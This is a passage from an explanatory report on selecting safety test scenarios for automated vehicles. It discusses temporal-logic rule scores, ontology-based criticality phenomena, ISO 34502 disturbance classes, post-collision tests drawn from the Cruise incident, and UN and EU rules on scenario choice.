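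Engineers can write such requirements in signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions that must hold over time, such as "remain stopped until the arm folds in". *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* uses it to specify how attacking vehicles move. In one group of scenarios, where the attacker braked in front of the test car, Flow Planner failed in 58 per cent of the altered scenarios and 9 per cent of the originals. The experiment shows that temporal logic can be used to generate demanding traffic, but it doesn't test compliance with traffic law.

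A rule score would almost certainly have selected the school-bus violations and Zoox's turns into the opposing lane. It would have selected Waymo's entries into closed lanes only if the tester's data included the cones, because a drive scored from the car's own object list appears legal if the software missed them. The Phoenix map had no hard edge between the pole and the drivable surface, so a drivable-area check might have found no violation in the car's path right up to the pole.

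Rules also have exceptions. A police officer's hand signal overrides a traffic light, and a driver may have to cross a lane marking to pass a stopped lorry. A score that leaves out too many of these exceptions flags sensible driving as a violation. A score also misses violations of any rule it doesn't include. For example, one that covers traffic lights but not hand signals would have missed the violation by the Waymo that drove on after it lost sight of the officer.

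### Lists of difficult circumstances

Testers can also look for conditions that tend to come before danger, such as a nursery school near the road at pick-up time, where children may run out before any braking metric has risen. German researchers use the term "criticality phenomena" for factors, or combinations of factors, associated with higher criticality.

*Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2022) puts such knowledge into an ontology, a formal description of object types and relations from which a program can draw conclusions. The program takes a traffic recording with road users, buildings, lane markings and weather, applies rules such as "this parked car hides that pedestrian", and lists the phenomena present in each scene.

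The program found 114,922 phenomena, or 628 per scene, in 16 drone recordings totalling three minutes from four intersections in Aachen. Most were hidden pieces of infrastructure, such as lane markings behind cars. Flagging hundreds of phenomena in every scene doesn't help a tester choose between scenes unless somebody decides which combinations matter.

Thresholds are a problem here too. In one recording, a car braked hard for a pedestrian who had been hidden behind parked vehicles, but the program didn't report strong braking because the deceleration was just below its threshold of 4.61 m/s². Before the conflict became acute, however, it did report that the pedestrian was hidden. A criticality metric based on visible road users would have given a later warning.

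There is still little evidence that particular phenomena predict conflicts. Among pairs of cars and pedestrians, occlusion occurred in seven of the eight with intersecting paths and in 61 per cent of the others. The correlation was only 0.04 and, with eight cases, could easily be due to chance. Processing the data also takes a lot of computation. Sampling 280 objects three times a second for 30 seconds produces about 25,000 entries and more than 600 million possible pairs of entries. Westhofen and colleagues reduce the computation by analysing most relations one scene at a time.

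The prototype had rules for heavy rain and occlusion, but none for glare, a chain across an entrance, or a pole inside the road's boundaries. The rain rule might have selected the flooded road, and the occlusion rule might have selected the hidden police officer.

Sima and colleagues made a simpler list of ten kinds of scenario, based partly on NHTSA's crash descriptions. The list includes bad weather, unusual signs and areas without lanes. They selected 229 frames from 12,146. The planner's average score was 56.5 on these frames, compared with 90.3 on the full set. Part of the drop results from the selection method, because they first sorted the recordings by how well a leading planner handled them.

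ISO 34502, an international standard for scenario-based safety evaluation, organises such lists by the source of the disturbance:

| Class of disturbance | What makes the situation difficult | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Something impairs sensing | Glare, rain, a dirty sensor, a hidden object |
| Traffic | Other road users' positions or movements | A car cutting in or braking |
| Vehicle control | Something impairs steering or braking | A slippery road, a gust of wind |

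The separation helps testers because most of the searches described earlier vary only the traffic. A tester who follows the standard must also consider smoke on an empty road. However, the standard covers only motorways and similar limited-access roads, not alleys or car parks. Learned failures can also occur without a disturbance. The Waymo cars that drove past school buses may have had a clear view, predictable traffic and a dry road.

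### Tests that start or continue after contact

A simulation has to keep running after the collision to test for the failure in which the Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian underneath it. One suitable score is the distance the car travels after its first stop while a person is touching it or underneath it. The Cruise robotaxi would have scored about 6 m and a car that stayed still would have scored zero, although the lowest TTC is the same for both.

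Many of these tests can leave out the collision and start with the person already beside or under the stationary car. Testing every combination of 12 positions, five postures and two lighting conditions takes 120 runs of a few seconds each. Developers could run some of these on a track with a dummy and a remotely operated brake.

A car that never moves would pass all of these tests, so they also need runs in which the road is clear and the car should set off. The simulator must also reproduce what the sensors detect at very short range. The Cruise robotaxi's lidar detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, and a simulator that supplied her exact position would have hidden the fault.

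These tests would plausibly have exposed the faults in the Cruise and Zoox software and, if the testers had included animals, the fault that killed the cat in San Francisco. The closest thing to experimental evidence for this is the simulations Cruise ran after its crash.

### How UN and EU rules approach the choice of scenarios

On 24 June 2026 the United Nations' forum on vehicle rules adopted its first international regulation for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The manufacturer must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough. A companion global technical regulation requires simulation, track tests, road tests and monitoring after the vehicle enters service, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

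Neither text makes a measure such as TTC the single test of safety. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes the draft global regulation as avoiding a single "bright-line performance metric". A session report published by GlobalAutoRegs describes the drafts as relying more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods with pass marks. This differs from UN Regulation 157, which uses a formula for cut-ins.

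The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles, contains a minimum list of traffic scenarios, such as lane changes and turns. The manufacturer must add others that suit the conditions in which the vehicle will drive. The list prevents the manufacturer from leaving out basic manoeuvres, but the quality of the added scenarios depends on how the manufacturer looks for them.

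Draft guidance to the UN rules, also published by GlobalAutoRegs, covers performance in nominal, critical and failure situations. Criticality metrics can help find the critical ones. A filter for low TTC drops most recordings of nominal situations, meaning everyday driving, so a manufacturer needs another way to choose among them. A random sample of ordinary drives, as in the mixed sampling described earlier, would give the empty closed lane and the slow approach to a pole some chance of selection.
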